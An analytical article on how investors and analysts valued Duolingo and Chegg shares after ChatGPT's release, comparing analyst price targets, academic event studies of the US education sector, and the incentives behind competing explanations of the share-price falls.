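UBS rated Duolingo a buy in all 15 updates it published between September 2023 and February 2026. This was good advice for the first year and a half, when the share price rose from $154 to $400. The table covers the period after that.

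| Date | Share price | UBS's target | Target above price by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | $400 | $500 | 25% |
| 19 October 2025 | $324 | $450 | 39% |
| 6 November 2025 | $194 | $285 | 47% |
| 27 February 2026 | $101 | $125 | 24% |

UBS's first and last targets in the table were almost equally far above the price, although the price fell by three quarters between them. Its analysts lowered their forecasts of user growth in October 2025, and that concern proved right. But the target mostly followed the price down, so it contained little independent information about what Duolingo was worth.

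Other analysts became cautious earlier. DA Davidson, an investment bank, cut Duolingo from buy to neutral in September 2025 and lowered its price target from $500 to $300, according to MarketBeat. After the November results, a Raymond James analyst defended the change of strategy despite the soft guidance, according to Barchart's *Should You Buy the Post-Earnings Plunge in Duolingo Stock?* (2025). User growth recovered, but anyone who bought at $194.50 after the fall was still down about 10% a year later.

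In Freedom Broker's *Duolingo shares up 7.3% but risks from AI competition remain* (2026), analyst Natalya Milchakova says Duolingo's prospects depend partly on competing with neural networks, which can already do many of the tasks involved in learning a language. The risk is plausible, but she doesn't say when it would affect Duolingo or by how much, so we can't really test her claim against the autumn results.

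DA Davidson analyst Wyatt Swanson raised Duolingo to buy on 18 August 2026, with a target of $160 when the shares cost about $140. *Evercore ISI Upgrade Drives Duolingo Stock Higher Following Strong Survey Data* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that his team tracks more than 170,000 users and that its data at the end of August pointed to third-quarter growth in daily users of 25.6% to 27.6%. Duolingo reported 29%, and the shares passed Swanson's target.

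Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI upgraded Duolingo around the start of September and set a price target of $210, or 20 times the adjusted EBITDA per share he expected in 2028. He relied on a survey, product improvements, outside firms' estimates of daily users and a model of what 100 million daily users would be worth. His forecast of 2028 earnings was 25% above the Wall Street average and can't be judged until then.

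Mahaney also compared Duolingo with Netflix, whose shares fell 70% in 2022 before product changes brought a recovery. He acknowledged that Duolingo lacks Netflix's scale and that its shares weren't as cheap. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that people choose Netflix because it recovered. Chegg's shares had also fallen by more than 70% before the ChatGPT warning, and they kept falling.

Most analysts were neutral on Duolingo in August, with 17 hold ratings, five favourable and two unfavourable (Estrada, 2026, *Duolingo Stock Jumped 7% Tuesday*). After the November results, Scotiabank and JPMorgan raised price targets that the shares had already passed. Scotiabank raised its target from $120 to $140, which was 13% below the previous day's share price (Johansen, 2026, *Duolingo (NASDAQ:DUOL) Stock Price Target Raised at Scotiabank*). JPMorgan raised its target from $135 to $155 and kept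 its neutral rating (Lincoln, 2026, *Duolingo (NASDAQ:DUOL) Given New $155.00 Price Target at JPMorgan Chase & Co*).

### Studies of many companies

Researchers have applied similar methods to the whole American education sector. They agree that its shares suffered after ChatGPT's release but disagree on which companies suffered most.

*Unleashing the wordsmith*, by Boungou, Wahyono and Subroto, is an event study of ChatGPT's launch. It found a significantly negative reaction among education shares, stronger for traditional education and training companies than for technology-based ones. *Has ChatGPT Disrupted the Education Sector in the U.S.?*, by Haugom, Lyócsa and Halousková, used a model that allows for calm and volatile periods. It found instead that education technology companies lagged benchmarks after the launch, while traditional ones were unaffected. Education technology shares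 also tended to do worse the day after public attention to ChatGPT rose.

The two studies may disagree because they cover different periods. In the first days after ChatGPT's launch, investors had to guess which companies were exposed, and Chegg's warning five months later gave them a reason to change their minds. One company can also move the average a lot in such a small sector. *Dampak Peluncuran ChatGPT terhadap Return Saham Perusahaan Pendidikan di Amerika Serikat*, an Indonesian study that also found a negative effect, covered 37 education companies. If all 37 counted equally, a 48% fall at Chegg alone would lower the group's return that day by 1.3 percentage points.

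Marcin Pietrzak found 59 company filings that mentioned ChatGPT between January and May 2023, according to Mirova's summary of the work. Only 23 came with a share-price move too large to attribute to chance, and Chegg dominated the negative moves.

Share-price reactions to launches are also hard to study, because investors may take time to work out what a new model means. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examines a Chinese model released on 20 January 2025 and places the market's reaction on 24–27 January. It warns that choosing the dates takes judgement and that other news can fall within the chosen period. Chegg's large falls came two and five months after ChatGPT's launch, so a study of the launch week would miss them.

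*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) looked at companies' costs. It used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could speed up, then scored the exposure of 2,518 listed companies by the jobs their employees did. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed fifth beat those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total. Investors apparently expected the most exposed companies to save on labour.

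The gain was larger for companies with more data, which Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest new competitors can't easily copy. Chegg seemed well placed because it paid people to write explanations and owned an enormous library of them, but its shares collapsed. That doesn't contradict the study, which separated AI's effect on labour from its effect on products.

### What Duolingo's recovery tests

Duolingo's shares fell as low as $88 in the year to August 2026, according to *Duolingo Stock Jumped 12% This Week. Here's Why D.A. Davidson Turned Bullish* (Diaz, 2026). Asianet Newsable (2026) attributes the stock's difficult start to the year to worries about slower growth and AI translation, and says better first-quarter results improved sentiment. By the morning of 4 November the price was $174, about double its low.

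Duolingo's share price fell and then recovered because investors' expectations changed. The company had more daily users in early 2026 than ever before, and its revenue was still growing by 27%, so the low price did not mean that learners were leaving. The price then doubled while revenue growth fell to 14%, because user growth had improved and investors expected revenue to follow.

Investors may still be worried about AI despite the recovery in Duolingo's shares, which have regained only about a fifth of what they lost from the peak. The price is 68% lower than in May 2025, while revenue over the latest four quarters is 46% higher than in the year to March 2025. If the number of shares has hardly changed, investors now pay about 78% less for each dollar of Duolingo's sales. Slower growth would explain some of that drop even without chatbots, and the peak price may have been too high.

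Since late 2024, Chegg's share price has fallen roughly in line with its sales. Its market value fell 61% between November 2024 and November 2026, from $191 million to $74 million, and revenue over the latest four quarters is 62% below the 2024 figure. Expectations had already collapsed by late 2024, but they can still get worse. Chegg beat its own revenue forecast for the third quarter of 2026, but its shares, which stood at $0.68 on 3 November, later closed at $0.50, according to Morningstar.

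### Who gains from each explanation

Managers usually own shares and need to keep staff and lenders confident, so they have reason to call bad news temporary. Rosensweig called the May 2023 plunge in Chegg's share price "extraordinarily overblown", according to a CNBC headline listed by Google News. Someone who bought Chegg shares at $9.01 that day had lost more than 90% by November 2026.

Analysts have mixed incentives. Their employers earn money from trading, and analysts need company managers to keep talking to them, which discourages sell ratings. UBS discloses that it trades Duolingo's shares as a market maker and holds at least 0.5% of them. This doesn't show that UBS's analysts were insincere. Banks do publish harsh views, including a run of sell ratings on Chegg, but many of those ratings came after the shares had fallen a long way.

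Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. MarketBeat's figures suggest that they had sold about 13% of Chegg's shares this way in spring 2024. They lose money if they are wrong, so a large bet is good evidence that they believed Chegg's share price would fall. It doesn't show whether they blamed chatbots, weak management or something else, and short sellers who speak publicly gain from making the problem sound worse.

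Shareholders who sue usually have to argue that a company hid something and that the price fell when the truth came out. Their lawyers, who are often paid from any settlement, therefore look for a large one-day fall with a hidden cause. For Chegg's fall in November 2021, they alleged that the hidden cause was cheating. The Duolingo lawsuits concern user growth. Ordinary disappointment about future sales would not win damages, even if it explained the fall better.
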